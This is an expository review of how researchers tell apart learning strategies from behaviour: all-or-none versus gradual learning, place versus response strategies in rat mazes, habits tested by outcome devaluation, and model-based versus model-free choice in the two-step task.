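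Neither of the simple models fit any of the eight data sets. The total misfit was 837 for the all-or-none model and 1,542 for the gradual one. The all-or-none model fit better than the gradual one on seven of the eight sets, but far less well than it had in Bower's experiment.

Jamison and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because people learn by ruling out wrong answers one at a time. When there are two answers, ruling out the wrong one is the same as learning the right one, so this model is identical to the all-or-none model. When there are four, someone who has ruled out two will guess right half the time instead of a quarter, and so will improve before their last error. On the data from Atkinson and Crothers, this model had a total misfit of 470, with no more free parameters than the all-or-none model. If people do learn this way, Bower could not have detected it, because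 his experiment had only two answers.

Atkinson and Crothers preferred a different explanation, which involves forgetting. In their model, learning takes three processes:

1. The person encodes the item, which means finding some way to recognise it. Until then they can only guess.
2. Each time the person sees the correct answer to an encoded item, it enters either long-term memory, where it stays, or short-term memory.
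3. Before the item comes round again, the person may forget an answer that is in short-term memory. They then have to guess, but they do not need to encode the item again.

This model also predicts that people improve before their last error. Early errors come mostly from items the person has never encoded, while later ones often come from items the person has forgotten after a few correct answers. The model's total misfit was 137, compared with 260 for the two-part model of Suppes and Ginsberg, which also has three free parameters.

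A version without the encoding step fitted nearly as well, with a misfit of 147 and one fewer parameter. Atkinson and Crothers were still inclined to reject it because it implies that the chance of an error right after another error stays the same throughout learning, and in six of the eight data sets this chance fell.

Forgetting would also make long lists harder to learn, because more items come between one appearance of an item and the next. Calfee and colleagues gave lists of 9, 15 or 21 items to three groups of 25 students, and the students learned longer lists more slowly. The two simple models can describe this result only if c has a different value for each list length.

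A full record of right and wrong answers still leaves some questions about memory open. Atkinson and Crothers compared two simpler models with an unlearned state, a short-term state and a long-term state. In one model, items can reach long-term memory only from short-term memory. In the other, they can reach it only from the unlearned state, so a person has to forget an item in short-term memory before learning it for good. With suitable parameters, the second model gives every possible sequence of right and wrong answers the same probability as the first. Unlike Anderson's imitations, neither model was built to copy the other.

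### Replacing the pairs that people missed

In *The Role of Repetition in Associative Learning* (1957), Irvin Rock changed the experiment to test whether learning is gradual. One group learned a list of pairs in the usual way. For the other group, Rock replaced every pair a person missed with a new one. If learning is gradual, people lose some partial learning with each replacement, so the second group should need more trials. Both groups needed about the same number, as they would if people had learned nothing about the pairs they missed.

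Critics objected that this procedure selects easy pairs. Suppose that half of the available pairs are easy and half are hard, and that a person has an 80% chance of learning an easy pair in one trial and a 20% chance of learning a hard one. If we ignore lucky guesses, a person in the second group keeps, on average, four easy pairs for every hard one after the first trial. After Rock replaces the missed pairs with new ones, about 65% of this person's list is easy, compared with 50% for someone in the first group. The easier list could make up for any partial learning lost when the missed pairs were removed.

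In 1962, Benton Underwood, Robert Rehula and Geoffrey Keppel found that new learners learned the lists produced by this kind of replacement faster than ordinary lists. This shows that replacement selects easier pairs, so the equal results of Rock's two groups are compatible with both gradual and all-or-none learning.

### Averages and individuals

William Estes warned in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data* (1956) that an average curve can hide how individuals learn. If one person learns suddenly on trial 3, another on trial 6 and another on trial 9, their average rises in stages, and with enough people it becomes a smooth curve that describes none of them. Estes thought averages were still useful, because researchers can work out what average a theory of individual learning predicts and compare that with the data. This comparison can rule out a theory, but it could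 not distinguish between Bower's two models.

One remedy is the backward learning curve, which the psychologist Keith Hayes proposed in 1953. The researcher lines up people's results at the trial where each person reached some standard, such as the start of ten correct answers in a row, rather than at their first trial, and averages backwards from there. The curve stays flat and then jumps if everyone learns suddenly, but slopes upwards before the standard is reached if everyone learns gradually.

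Backward curves can mislead too. A run of correct answers starts either on the first trial or just after an error, so the curve always jumps where the run begins, even if the person learned gradually. The trials before the run are the evidence for whether learning was gradual or sudden. Sudden learning can also look gradual in the average if the researcher puts the moment of learning too early or too late for some people, which can happen when someone who is still guessing gets several answers right by luck.

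Researchers can also look for the change in each learner separately. In *The learning curve* (2004), Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam examined records of pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice in several standard learning tasks. The group averages rose smoothly, but most individual animals went abruptly from the level of an untrained animal to about the level of a trained one, at different times.

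Gradual learning can also produce such a jump in behaviour. Gallistel and colleagues suggest that an animal may gather evidence, for example that a light predicts food, and start to respond only when it has enough. A steadily growing association could have the same effect if the animal responds only once the association passes a threshold.

Bower found that people made almost as many further errors after getting a word pair wrong on trial 6 as after getting one wrong on trial 1. If a hidden association grew a little on every trial, they would have been closer to the threshold by trial 6 and should have made fewer further errors. This is only moderate evidence against a hidden association, because harder items could have masked a decline.

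### Finding a rule or memorising

Schlegelmilch, Dinu and colleagues (2025), in *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning*, compared two strategies they had taught people. On each of 160 trials, 44 people chose between two pictures, for example of butterflies, to win money. The eight pictures differed in their antennae, wings and tail, and four were winners. The feedback was correct only 80% of the time.

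Everyone solved two problems on different days. In one, a rule that combined two features determined which pictures were winners. For example, the winners might have square antennae with one kind of wing or diamond-shaped antennae with the other kind. The other problem had no such rule, so people had to memorise the pictures.

The average learning curves for the two problems were nearly identical, and people reached 80% accuracy about equally soon, but the individual curves were very different. People went from guessing to 80% accuracy in about 5 trials on average with the rule, and in about 28 when they memorised. Their eye movements also differed. Once people had found the rule, they looked less at the feature that did not matter, while those who were memorising kept looking at all three features.

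The researchers told people which strategy to use and gave them practice in it, so the study is good evidence that an average curve can hide a difference in strategy. It is weaker evidence that we can infer a person's strategy from how steep their curve is, especially as the two problems were different.

The gradual curves of the people who memorised may also be averages of sudden learning. A rule gives the answers for all eight pictures at once, but someone who memorises has to learn each picture separately. Even if they learn each one suddenly, they will learn different pictures at different times, so their accuracy over all eight will rise gradually. To check this, we would need to track each picture separately, as Bower did with each pair of letters.

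### Repeated lists

The same problem affected research on repetition for decades. In 1961, Donald Hebb read people lists of nine digits and asked them to repeat each list immediately. One list kept recurring among the others, and on average people got steadily better at it. Most researchers concluded that each repetition strengthens the memory a little, whether or not people notice the repetition.

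In *Revisiting Hebb*, Musfeld and Oberauer (2026) challenge both conclusions. They analysed about 300 people who saw the same nine consonants 20 times, and about 300 who saw the same six coloured squares 30 times. Their statistical model estimates when each person starts to improve and how fast, and it allows for people who never improve. The model could have found slow improvement from the first repetition, but people who learned the list typically showed no improvement for a while and then improved quickly. Many people never learned it.

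Musfeld and Oberauer think that people start to learn the repeated list when they notice the repetition. Three earlier studies had found that noticing made no difference, but they had let the estimated starting level differ between the repeated list and the other lists, although a repeated list is as new as any other the first time it appears. When Musfeld and Oberauer reanalysed the data with equal starting levels, people who noticed the repetition learned much more than people who did not.

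Noticing could still be a result of learning. To test this, Musfeld and Oberauer used experiments in which people said after every list whether they had seen it before. Everyone who both noticed the repetition and learned the list noticed it before they began to improve or at about the same time. This is good evidence about the order of events, although being asked about repetition after every list may have led people to look for it. Some learning may also happen without noticing, because people who said at the end that they had not noticed any repetition still improved very slightly on the consonants, but not on the squares.

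## Rats in a maze: one correct turn, two ways of choosing it

Bower could test two theories of learning against each other because they predict different patterns of errors. But in a simple maze, two strategies can lead to the same choice on every trial. Suppose a cross-shaped maze has arms pointing north, south, east and west. A rat always starts at the end of the south arm, a door blocks the north arm, and food is always at the end of the east arm. After some practice, the rat turns right at the centre nearly every time.

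The rat may have learned where the food is in relation to things it can see in the room, such as a window. Psychologists call this a place strategy. Or it may have learned to turn right, which they call a response strategy. To find out which strategy the rat uses, researchers can start it from the north arm instead:

| Start | Place strategy | Response strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South (training) | Turns right, into the east arm | Turns right, into the east arm |
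| North (probe test) | Turns left, into the east arm | Turns right, into the west arm |

*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes the dispute that led to such mazes. Clark Hull held that rewards strengthen links between stimuli and responses, so a rat in a maze learns a set of turns. Edward Tolman held that rats learn the layout of their surroundings and what to expect there. In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats that started sometimes from one arm and sometimes from the opposite one. In one task, the food stayed in the same place, so the rats had to head for that place whichever arm they started from. In another, the experimenters moved the food so that the same turn always led to it. The rats learned the first task much faster, and Tolman's group concluded that heading for a place was the simpler and more primitive tendency.

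That experiment shows which strategy is easier to learn when only one of them works, but not which one a rat uses when both work. In 1947, Blodgett and McCutchan trained rats from a single starting arm, in plain surroundings with one landmark, a reflective disc. When they moved the disc to the other side of the room, most of the rats still made their usual turn.

If the rats had followed the disc, Blodgett and McCutchan would have counted them as place learners. But Goodman points out that such rats might only have learned to run towards a shiny object, which is the kind of link between stimulus and response that Hull had in mind. Later researchers put many objects around the maze and moved the rat's starting point instead.

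The experiments of the next ten years gave mixed results. Rats tended to go by place when there was plenty to see around the maze, and by turn when there was little. Frank Restle, who reviewed this work in 1957, concluded that rats use whatever relevant cues they have, and are neither place learners nor response learners by nature. He thought further experiments to settle the question would be fruitless.

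### Silencing one part of the brain

Neuroscientists returned to the maze when they began to suspect that the two strategies depend on different parts of the brain. In *Inactivation of hippocampus or caudate-nucleus with lidocaine differentially affects expression*, Packard and McGaugh (1996) studied the hippocampus, which is important for remembering places, and the caudate nucleus, which is involved in habits.

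They trained rats once a day for seven days, always with the same starting arm and the same food arm. On day 8 they gave each rat a probe test from the opposite arm. They then trained the rats for another seven days and gave them a second probe test on day 16. Shortly before each test, they infused one of the two regions with lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily stops it from working, or with a solution that contained no drug. Packard, in *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, summarises the results:

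| Infusion before the test | Day 8 | Day 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No drug, in either region | Most rats went to the old place | Most rats made the old turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | The preference for the old place disappeared | Most rats made the old turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Most rats went to the old place | Most rats went to the old place |

The rats that received no drug switched from a place strategy to a response strategy during the second week. Both strategies led to the same correct choice throughout training, so a graph of the rats' accuracy would not have shown the switch. Someone who saw only that graph might have thought the rats had finished learning by the time their accuracy levelled off.

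Rats could still use the place strategy after the switch. When Packard and McGaugh silenced the caudate nucleus on day 16, most rats went to the old place, so they must still have known where it was. If they had merely lost the habit of turning, they would have split about evenly between the two arms. *Place versus response learning revisited* tested the two kinds of learning separately, in a maze with arms like the spokes of a wheel, and found that well-trained rats had learned both strongly. A probe test from the opposite arm therefore shows which strategy prevails when the two conflict, but it does not show that the rat has only that one.

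Silencing the hippocampus removed the preference for the place on day 8 but left the turning habit intact on day 16. Silencing the caudate nucleus did the reverse. General confusion caused by the drug would not explain this whole pattern. Neuroscientists call it a double dissociation, and it is good evidence that the two strategies depend on different parts of the brain.

### What separated the two strategies

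Packard and McGaugh varied the starting arm, the amount of training and brain function. Only the change of starting arm made the two strategies lead to different choices. Without that change, even severe brain damage can go unnoticed. Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze*, destroyed the hippocampus in 12 rats and then trained them from a single starting arm. These rats needed 29 trials on average to learn the task, and ten rats given sham surgery needed 32, which was not a reliable difference. When both groups started from the opposite arm, most of the rats with damage repeated the turn they had made in training, while most of the others went to the same place as before.

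The amount of training affected which strategy the rats used, but it does not reliably predict the strategy of any particular rat. Goodman describes experiments in which rats swimming through a water-filled maze often preferred the turn from the start of training, perhaps because swimming is stressful. Stress also makes rats on dry land more likely to rely on turns. In another experiment, rats that had to solve a separate memory problem during training did not switch to a response strategy.

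In 1999, Packard showed that rats with the same amount of training can use different strategies. After some of the early training sessions, he infused glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to excite one another, into either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus. On both day 8 and day 16, rats that received it in the hippocampus mostly went to the old place, while those that received it in the caudate nucleus mostly made the old turn.

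Lidocaine revealed a strategy that the rats had learned but were no longer using. Neither their training record nor an ordinary probe test would have shown it.

### Going to the right place without a plan

A rat can return to the old place without thinking about the food there. Suppose it has learned a fixed rule, "at the centre, head for the window", and the window is to the east. Starting from the north, it will go east and count as a place learner, even if it has no expectation of what it will find.

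Dollé, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2018), in *Interactions of spatial strategies producing generalization gradient and blocking*, found a similar ambiguity when they simulated rats swimming to a platform hidden just below the surface of a pool. If the platform stayed in the same place, a simulated rat could find it by planning a route or by learning which direction to take from each point in the pool. Both versions reproduced the behaviour of real rats. When the platform moved every four trials, only the version that planned adapted as quickly as real rats do.

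Another way to find out whether an animal acts on an expectation is to change how much it wants the reward. Researchers call this outcome devaluation, and they developed it in experiments on lever pressing. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the standard procedure:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the researchers let the rat eat its fill of the pellets, or they make it feel sick after eating them.
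3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces any food.

If the rat presses because it expects pellets, which psychologists call goal-directed action, it should press less now that it does not want them. If the sight of the lever triggers pressing, which they call a habit, the rat should carry on as before. Step 3 must be run without pellets. Otherwise the rat could learn from new experience that pressing leads to something unpleasant, and even a habit would weaken.

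Two rats may press a lever equally often while they still want the food, one because it is pursuing a goal and the other out of habit. Adams, Dickinson and their colleagues found that after moderate training, rats press less when they no longer want the food, but after extensive training they keep pressing. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes goal-directed action as model-based, because the animal works out what an action leads to and what that is worth now. It describes habit as model-free, because the animal relies on how much reward the action has brought in the past. Researchers have looked for the same difference in human choices.

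This difference can arise within the same animals without changing how often they press. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, rats could press two levers that had earned different foods. After eating their fill of one food, they pressed its lever less than the other, both in the place where they had trained and in one where they had eaten ordinary chow. In a third place, where they had eaten junk food, they pressed the two levers about equally. Their overall rate of pressing was similar in all three places, so it did not reveal that their reasons for pressing had changed.

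### Unwanted chocolate in the maze

Kosaki and colleagues combined devaluation with the probe test from the opposite arm. They trained 24 rats to find chocolate-flavoured pellets in a maze with a fixed starting arm. Each rat then had two probe tests on different days, with no food in the maze. Before one test it had an hour to eat as many pellets as it liked, and before the other it had an hour with its ordinary food.

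| Food before the test | Went to the old place | Made the old turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary food | 14 | 10 |
| Chocolate pellets | 6 | 18 |

At least eight rats must have changed their choice. Kosaki and colleagues conclude that the place strategy, unlike the response strategy, depends on wanting the food. When the rats no longer wanted the chocolate, they relied less on the place strategy and more on the turning habit.

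However, the rats may have deliberately avoided the place where they expected more chocolate, which would make their "habitual" turn goal-directed. Kosaki and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because such rats should have hesitated. The rats took 11.7 seconds on average after eating chocolate and 9.8 seconds after ordinary food, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that they didn't hesitate, because the times varied so much that the test could easily have missed a modest delay.

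The experiment on rats with a damaged hippocampus provides better evidence. These rats mostly made the old turn whether or not they had just eaten the pellets, as we would expect of a habit. The rats with sham surgery mostly went to the old place in both conditions, but they took longer to get there when they had eaten the pellets. So devaluation changed what normal rats chose in one experiment and how fast they ran in the other. Kosaki and colleagues suggest that, because there was more to see around their maze, the rats in the second experiment had hardly learned the turn and so had no habit to use instead. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

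Even if a rat does respond to a change in the value of the food, it may not be planning a route step by step. Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020), in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, reproduced the main results of both maze studies with a model that uses a shortcut. For each place s, the model's hippocampus stores M(s, s′), the number of times the rat can expect to visit each place s′ in future, with later visits counting for less. It stores the reward at each place, R(s′), separately. The value of being at s is then:

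V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

The sum runs over all places s′. Suppose a rat is one step from the food, each step of delay reduces the value by 10%, and there is no other reward. M is then 0.9 for the place with the food. If the food is worth 1 to a hungry rat, V is 0.9. If the rat eats its fill and the food is now worth only 0.1, V immediately falls to 0.09. A model-free learner would have stored only the final value of 0.9, so it would have to return to the food and find it less rewarding before that value fell.

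Devaluation can distinguish this rat from one with a fixed habit, but not from one that plans, even though this rat never has to imagine its route when it makes a choice. Researchers could distinguish it from a planner by changing the layout of the maze instead of the value of the food. A planner could use the new layout as soon as it knew about the change, while this rat's stored expectations about future visits would be out of date.

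### Whether a test changes the strategy

An unfamiliar starting point might make a rat stop and look around. The rat might then use its knowledge of the room, even if it had turned by habit in training. In that case, the probe test itself would have changed the rat's strategy, so the result would not show how the rat chose its turns in training.

An experiment on mice by De Leonibus and colleagues gives some reason to worry about this. After long training, devaluing the food did not affect the choices of mice that started from the usual arm, but it did affect those that started from the opposite arm. Perhaps the new start made the mice act less habitually. Kosaki and colleagues offer a different explanation. These mice kept running the maze while the experimenters were making the food unpleasant, so some of them found the unpleasant food at the goal, which may have weakened the habit directly.

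The objection does not explain the results of Packard and McGaugh very well. If a new starting point always made rats look around, most rats would have gone to the old place on day 16 as well. The start was slightly less new by then, because the rats had already had one probe test. But in Packard's later study, the rats given glutamate in the caudate nucleus mostly made the old turn on day 8, though they had never started from that arm before.

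A rat may also learn from the first test that the food is not always there, which could affect how it behaves in the second. Kosaki and colleagues gave half of their rats the test with unwanted chocolate first and the other half that test second. In each half, nine rats made the old turn and three went to the old place, so the order seems to have made little difference.

Testing rats from their usual starting point would avoid the new view, but not every problem. The rats in the junk-food study pressed familiar levers, but the surroundings still affected whether they pressed out of habit. We learn most about training from a probe test that changes as little as possible besides what separates the strategies.

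### Longer training in people

If longer training turns rats' actions into habits, it might do the same in people, and in 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues reported that it does. They trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three, then had each person eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack.

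De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to show that longer training produces stronger habits, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed a pedal with the left or right foot to avoid a mild electric shock to the wrist on that side. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that this wrist was safe. The students with more practice should have been more likely to keep pressing the pedal for the safe wrist, but they were not. Two of the other experiments repeated Tricomi's task.

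All of these experiments had more people in each group than Tricomi's, enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect about half as large, so the five failures are unlikely to be bad luck. But people may still form habits through repetition that these tasks are poor at revealing. Someone who has just heard that one wrist is safe can probably stop pressing by paying attention, even if practice has given them some tendency to press.

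Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, suspected that laboratory sessions are too short, too close together and too unlike daily life. They gave 133 people a phone game in which they could dig for gold, worth real money, whenever they liked. Each visit cost a little gold. On day 3 for some people and day 10 for others, the game showed a message that their warehouse was full, so digging any more that day could only lose them gold.

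According to the researchers' statistical model, visits fell by about 88% from the day before in the group with short training, and by about 77% and 72% in the two groups with longer training. When people got a few seconds to collect gold at a cost, those with longer training cut back about as much as the others, so they seem to have understood just as well that the gold was now worthless to them.

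We would expect this result if longer training strengthens habits, but other analyses of the same data were less clear. Gera and colleagues also scored how far each person adapted to the full warehouse, and the average was nearly the same after short training (0.47) as after long training (0.45). In an unplanned analysis, the scores after long training looked like a mixture of two groups, one that had formed a habit and one that had not. If so, people differed in a way that the average does not show, as in the studies of repeated lists.

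*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a task that produces inflexible responses in people within about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half of the participants in one version and 30% in another, and have not yet checked whether its results match those of other tests of habit or people's habits in daily life.

De Wit and colleagues also note that a person might keep working for something they no longer want either because the habit is unusually strong or because they are unusually bad at acting on their goals. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, often do badly on devaluation tests. Many researchers have taken this as a sign of strong habits, but de Wit and colleagues think weak goal-directed control may be the better explanation, because extra training did not make healthy people do worse on the same kinds of test.

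## The two-step task: habits that look like planning

Devaluing a reward tests a strategy only once, after training. Neuroscientists wanted a task that would test it on every trial, so that they could compare people's choices with their brain activity as both changed. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced what is now known as the two-step task.

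On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols, A and B. A usually leads to one place, a, and B to another, b. The places are screens of different colours. On 30% of trials, the choice leads to the other place instead, which researchers call a rare transition. Each place has two more symbols. The person picks one, and it pays out either money or nothing. Each of these four symbols has its own chance of paying out, which drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so there is always more to learn about them.

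Suppose someone chooses A, arrives at b by a rare transition, and wins. A model-free learner tends to choose A again because a reward followed it. A model-based learner, or planner, tends to switch to B because B leads more reliably to b, where the reward was. After a common transition, both tend to repeat a rewarded choice.

### One trial in numbers

The simplest model-free learner updates the value of A after choosing it:

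Q(A) ← (1 − α) Q(A) + α r

Here r is 1 for a reward and 0 for no reward, and α is the learning rate, the share of the old value that the new outcome replaces. The planner uses the same rule only for the symbols at a and b. It calculates the value of A afresh on each trial:

Q(A) = P(a | A) V(a) + P(b | A) V(b)

P(a | A) is the chance that A leads to a, which is 0.7, and V(a) is the value of the better symbol at a.

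Suppose all values start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2. After the rare transition and the reward, the model-free value of A rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60, while B stays at 0.50. For the planner, V(b) rises to 0.60 and V(a) stays at 0.50. The planner then values A at 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.53 and B at 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.57.

This table covers all four possible trials after a choice of A. To keep the sums short, each place in this example has only one symbol.

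| After choosing A | Model-free values of A and B | Planner's values of A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common transition, reward | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.57 and 0.53 |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.53 and 0.57 |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.43 and 0.47 |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.47 and 0.43 |

The model-free learner prefers A after any reward. The planner prefers A when a common transition led to a reward or a rare one did not. This pattern is a statistical interaction between reward and transition, and many researchers have treated it as the signature of planning.

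Both learners choose partly at random, so their preferences show up only over many trials. With a typical amount of randomness, the model-free learner would choose A again about 62% of the time after a rare transition and a reward, and the planner would do so about 45% of the time.

### A mixture of the two

In a study by Daw and colleagues, 17 people completed about 200 trials each. On average, they were more likely to repeat a choice after a reward, as a model-free learner would be, but they also showed the planning signature. Fourteen of the 17 showed the effect of reward, ten showed the planning signature, and seven showed both.

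Daw and colleagues then fitted a hybrid model, in which a person calculates both kinds of value and combines them:

Q = w Q(planner) + (1 − w) Q(model-free)

The weight w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a pure model-free learner. The median weight was 0.39. In the worked trial, someone with this weight would value A at 0.57 and B at 0.53, so they would tend to stay. The hybrid fitted the group's choices better than either strategy alone.

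The brain scans unexpectedly showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region researchers had linked to model-free learning, also reflected the planner's values. This effect was stronger in people whose choices showed more planning, which suggests that w measures a real difference between people. However, Daw and colleagues used the same two learners to analyse the scans, so the agreement between scans and choices does not show that the difference is one between planning and habit.

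### When planning earns nothing

In the original task, planning earns little or no extra reward. Akam and colleagues simulated a model-free learner and a planner for 100,000 trials each, with settings chosen to earn as much as possible. The model-free learner was rewarded on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%. Neither did reliably better than a learner that chose between A and B at random and learned only about the symbols at a and b.

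Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found the same over a wide range of settings and identified five reasons:

- The symbols' chances of paying out are too similar.
- These chances drift so slowly that a model-free learner can keep up.
- Rare transitions often take the planner to the wrong place.
- Each place offers a choice of two symbols, so there is often a fairly good one wherever the person ends up.
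- A single win or loss reveals little about a symbol's chance of paying out.

Kool and colleagues designed a version that avoids these problems, and people planned more in it. A low w in the original task may therefore mean that a person can plan but has little reason to.

Researchers who study animals also wanted planning to earn more reward, because animals often give up on a demanding strategy that earns them little. Akam and colleagues analysed a reduced version of the task with this aim. Common transitions happen 80% of the time, and each place has only one option. One place gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version, the model-free learner was rewarded on 59.4% of trials and the planner on 64.9%.

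### A false sign of planning

In the reduced task, however, the model-free learner also showed the planning signature, although it ignores transitions completely. To see why, suppose that a is currently the better place, so A is the better choice. The chance of each kind of trial then depends on what the learner chose:

| Kind of trial | After choosing A | After choosing B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common transition, reward | 64% | 16% |
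| Rare transition, reward | 4% | 16% |
| Common transition, no reward | 16% | 64% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 16% | 4% |

A learner that wins on 59.4% of trials must be making the better choice about three-quarters of the time. At that rate, about 92% of its rewards after common transitions come from the better choice, compared with 43% after rare transitions. The better choice is usually the one the learner already valued more, so it will probably repeat it. If it has just made the worse choice, perhaps at random, it is more likely to switch back. It therefore repeats rewarded choices more often after common transitions than after rare ones, even though a reward raises the value of the choice by the same rule in both cases.

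Researchers can correct for this by adding a variable that records whether each choice was the better one at the time. When Akam and colleagues did so, the model-free learner's false signature disappeared. The planner's signature remained but was about a third smaller. In the original task, the distortion was so slight that they did not think it affected the published studies of people.

Small changes to the original design can bring the problem back. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, found the false signature when they fixed the chance of reward at 80% in one place and 20% in the other, but not when they fixed both at 50%. They also found that when both places gave a reward 80% of the time, planners repeated their choices less often after common transitions than after rare ones. Because the expected pattern depends on such details, they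 advise researchers to simulate both kinds of learner on every new design.

### Fixed rules that look like planning

Even the corrected analysis can mistake a habit for planning. Akam and colleagues simulated a learner called reward-as-cue, which treats the outcome of the last trial as a signal for what to do next. By ordinary model-free learning, it acquires four rules for the reduced task:

- After a reward at a, choose A.
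- After a reward at b, choose B.
- After no reward at a, choose B.
- After no reward at b, choose A.

A reward at b leads this learner to choose B whether it got there by a common or a rare transition, so it shows the planning signature. But it never works out where A or B leads. The last outcome indicates the better place 80% of the time, so its rules work well, and this learner earned more than the simpler model-free ones. We can still tell it apart from a planner because its choices depend only on the most recent trial, while a planner's also depend on earlier trials, with gradually decreasing weight.

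A more sophisticated learner, called latent-state, passes this test too. It assumes the world is always in one of two hidden states, one where a is the better place and one where b is, and uses each outcome as evidence about the current state. If it starts undecided and gets a reward at b, its probability that b is better rises to 80%. A second reward at b raises it to 94%, and then a trial at b without a reward lowers it back to 80%. (These figures ignore the small chance that the places have just swapped.) The learner then follows a fixed rule of choosing B if b is probably better and A if a is. It earned about as much as the planner, and its choices depended on past trials in much the same way.

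Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two by fitting models. In a model recovery test, each learner's own model fitted its simulated choices best. But the differences in fit were small, especially in the original task, and the simulations had far more trials than the roughly 200 a person usually completes. Real learners may also mix strategies, or use one that none of the models describes exactly.

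A better test would occasionally reverse the transitions, so that A usually leads to b and B to a. A planner that keeps track of the transitions can adapt directly, but someone who has only learned to choose B when b is better will make the wrong choice. Starting a rat from a new arm of a maze tests its strategy in much the same way. But when Castro Rodrigues et al. (2022) tried a version with such reversals, most people found it too complex.

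In most studies of people, the participants know how the transitions work and have few trials in which to discover a shortcut. Akam and colleagues therefore doubt that these strategies explain most of the apparent planning in people. They are more concerned about animals, which often train for a long time before the experiment begins.

A person may also use their knowledge of the transitions when the reward arrives, instead of planning at the next choice. If A leads to b through a rare transition and they get a reward, they could raise the value of B, because B usually leads to b. On the next trial they would only have to compare two stored values.

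Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, found evidence that people do something like this. Participants chose between coloured shapes, having learned that only the colour affected where a choice led. They also rated how likely each shape was to bring a reward. Across 26 people, a shape's rating depended on the combination of reward and transition the last time they chose it. If people used their knowledge only to plan ahead, the irrelevant shapes should not have gained value in this way. So their knowledge probably affected what they learned at the time of the reward, though they may also have planned ahead.

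### Hidden states in mice

In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) studied mice on a two-step task. In the standard account of model-free learning, dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, and this signal changes the value of its actions. The dopamine activity in these mice resembled such a signal, but it reflected values that depended on the structure of the task.

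Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then activated or inhibited the dopamine neurons at the outcome. If the dopamine signal were what made mice repeat rewarded choices, this should have changed their later choices, but it did not. Real rewards strongly affected the same mice's choices, so the mice were not simply ignoring earlier trials. They may instead have used rewards as evidence about the hidden state of the task, as the latent-state learner does.

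A neural network model reproduced these results. One part, representing the cortex, learned to track hidden states by predicting what would happen next. Another, representing the basal ganglia, learned which actions were valuable in each state. The model shows that the explanation can work, although a different mechanism might produce the same results. The effect of changing dopamine is stronger evidence against the simple model-free account than the mice's choices alone, because the latent-state learner and the planner behave so similarly.

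*Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) reports related evidence from a simpler task, in which mice chose between two options and the hidden state switched at random. Models that infer the hidden state from rewards fit both the mice's choices and their measured dopamine release better than the competing models did. The researchers first compared the models on choices alone, so the dopamine measurements provided a further check.

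Some researchers have changed their terminology to avoid claiming too much. Miranda et al. (2019) trained two rhesus monkeys on a two-stage task and describe part of the monkeys' learning as "model-sensitive" instead of model-based, because choices alone do not reveal the mechanism.

### Planners that look partly model-free

A planner with the wrong idea of how the task works can also be mistaken for a partly model-free learner. Feher da Silva and Hare began to suspect this when rewards in one of their experiments made people less likely to repeat a choice, which neither strategy could explain. They concluded that people had misunderstood the task.

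*Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, a 2018 conference poster, simulated two kinds of muddled planner. One wrongly believes that choosing a particular first symbol halves the value of the symbols that come next. The other learns at a rate of 0.8 after common transitions but only 0.2 after rare ones, as a person might if they thought rare transitions hardly counted. The usual analyses classed both as mixtures of planning and model-free learning.

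This happens, for example, when the planner with two learning rates starts with all its values at 0.5 and there is one symbol at each place. After a common transition and a reward, it values A 0.16 more than B, and after a rare transition and a reward, it values A 0.04 less. The average is 0.06 in favour of A, so a reward seems to make the planner repeat its choice whatever the transition, which is supposed to be the mark of model-free learning.

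Feher da Silva and Hare also gave 45 people one of two versions of the task with a story about magic carpets or spaceships. The story gave a reason for the rare transitions, while the rewards and transitions had the same probabilities as in the original task. The hybrid model gave these people much higher planning weights than people who had received older instructions:

| Version | People | Median planning weight, w |
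| --- | --- | --- |
| Daw and colleagues | 17 | 0.39 |
| Kool and colleagues' replication | 206 | 0.27 |
| Magic carpet and spaceship stories | 45 | 0.76 and 0.79 |

The planning signature was also about 5.9 times as large in both story versions as in the replication by Kool and colleagues.

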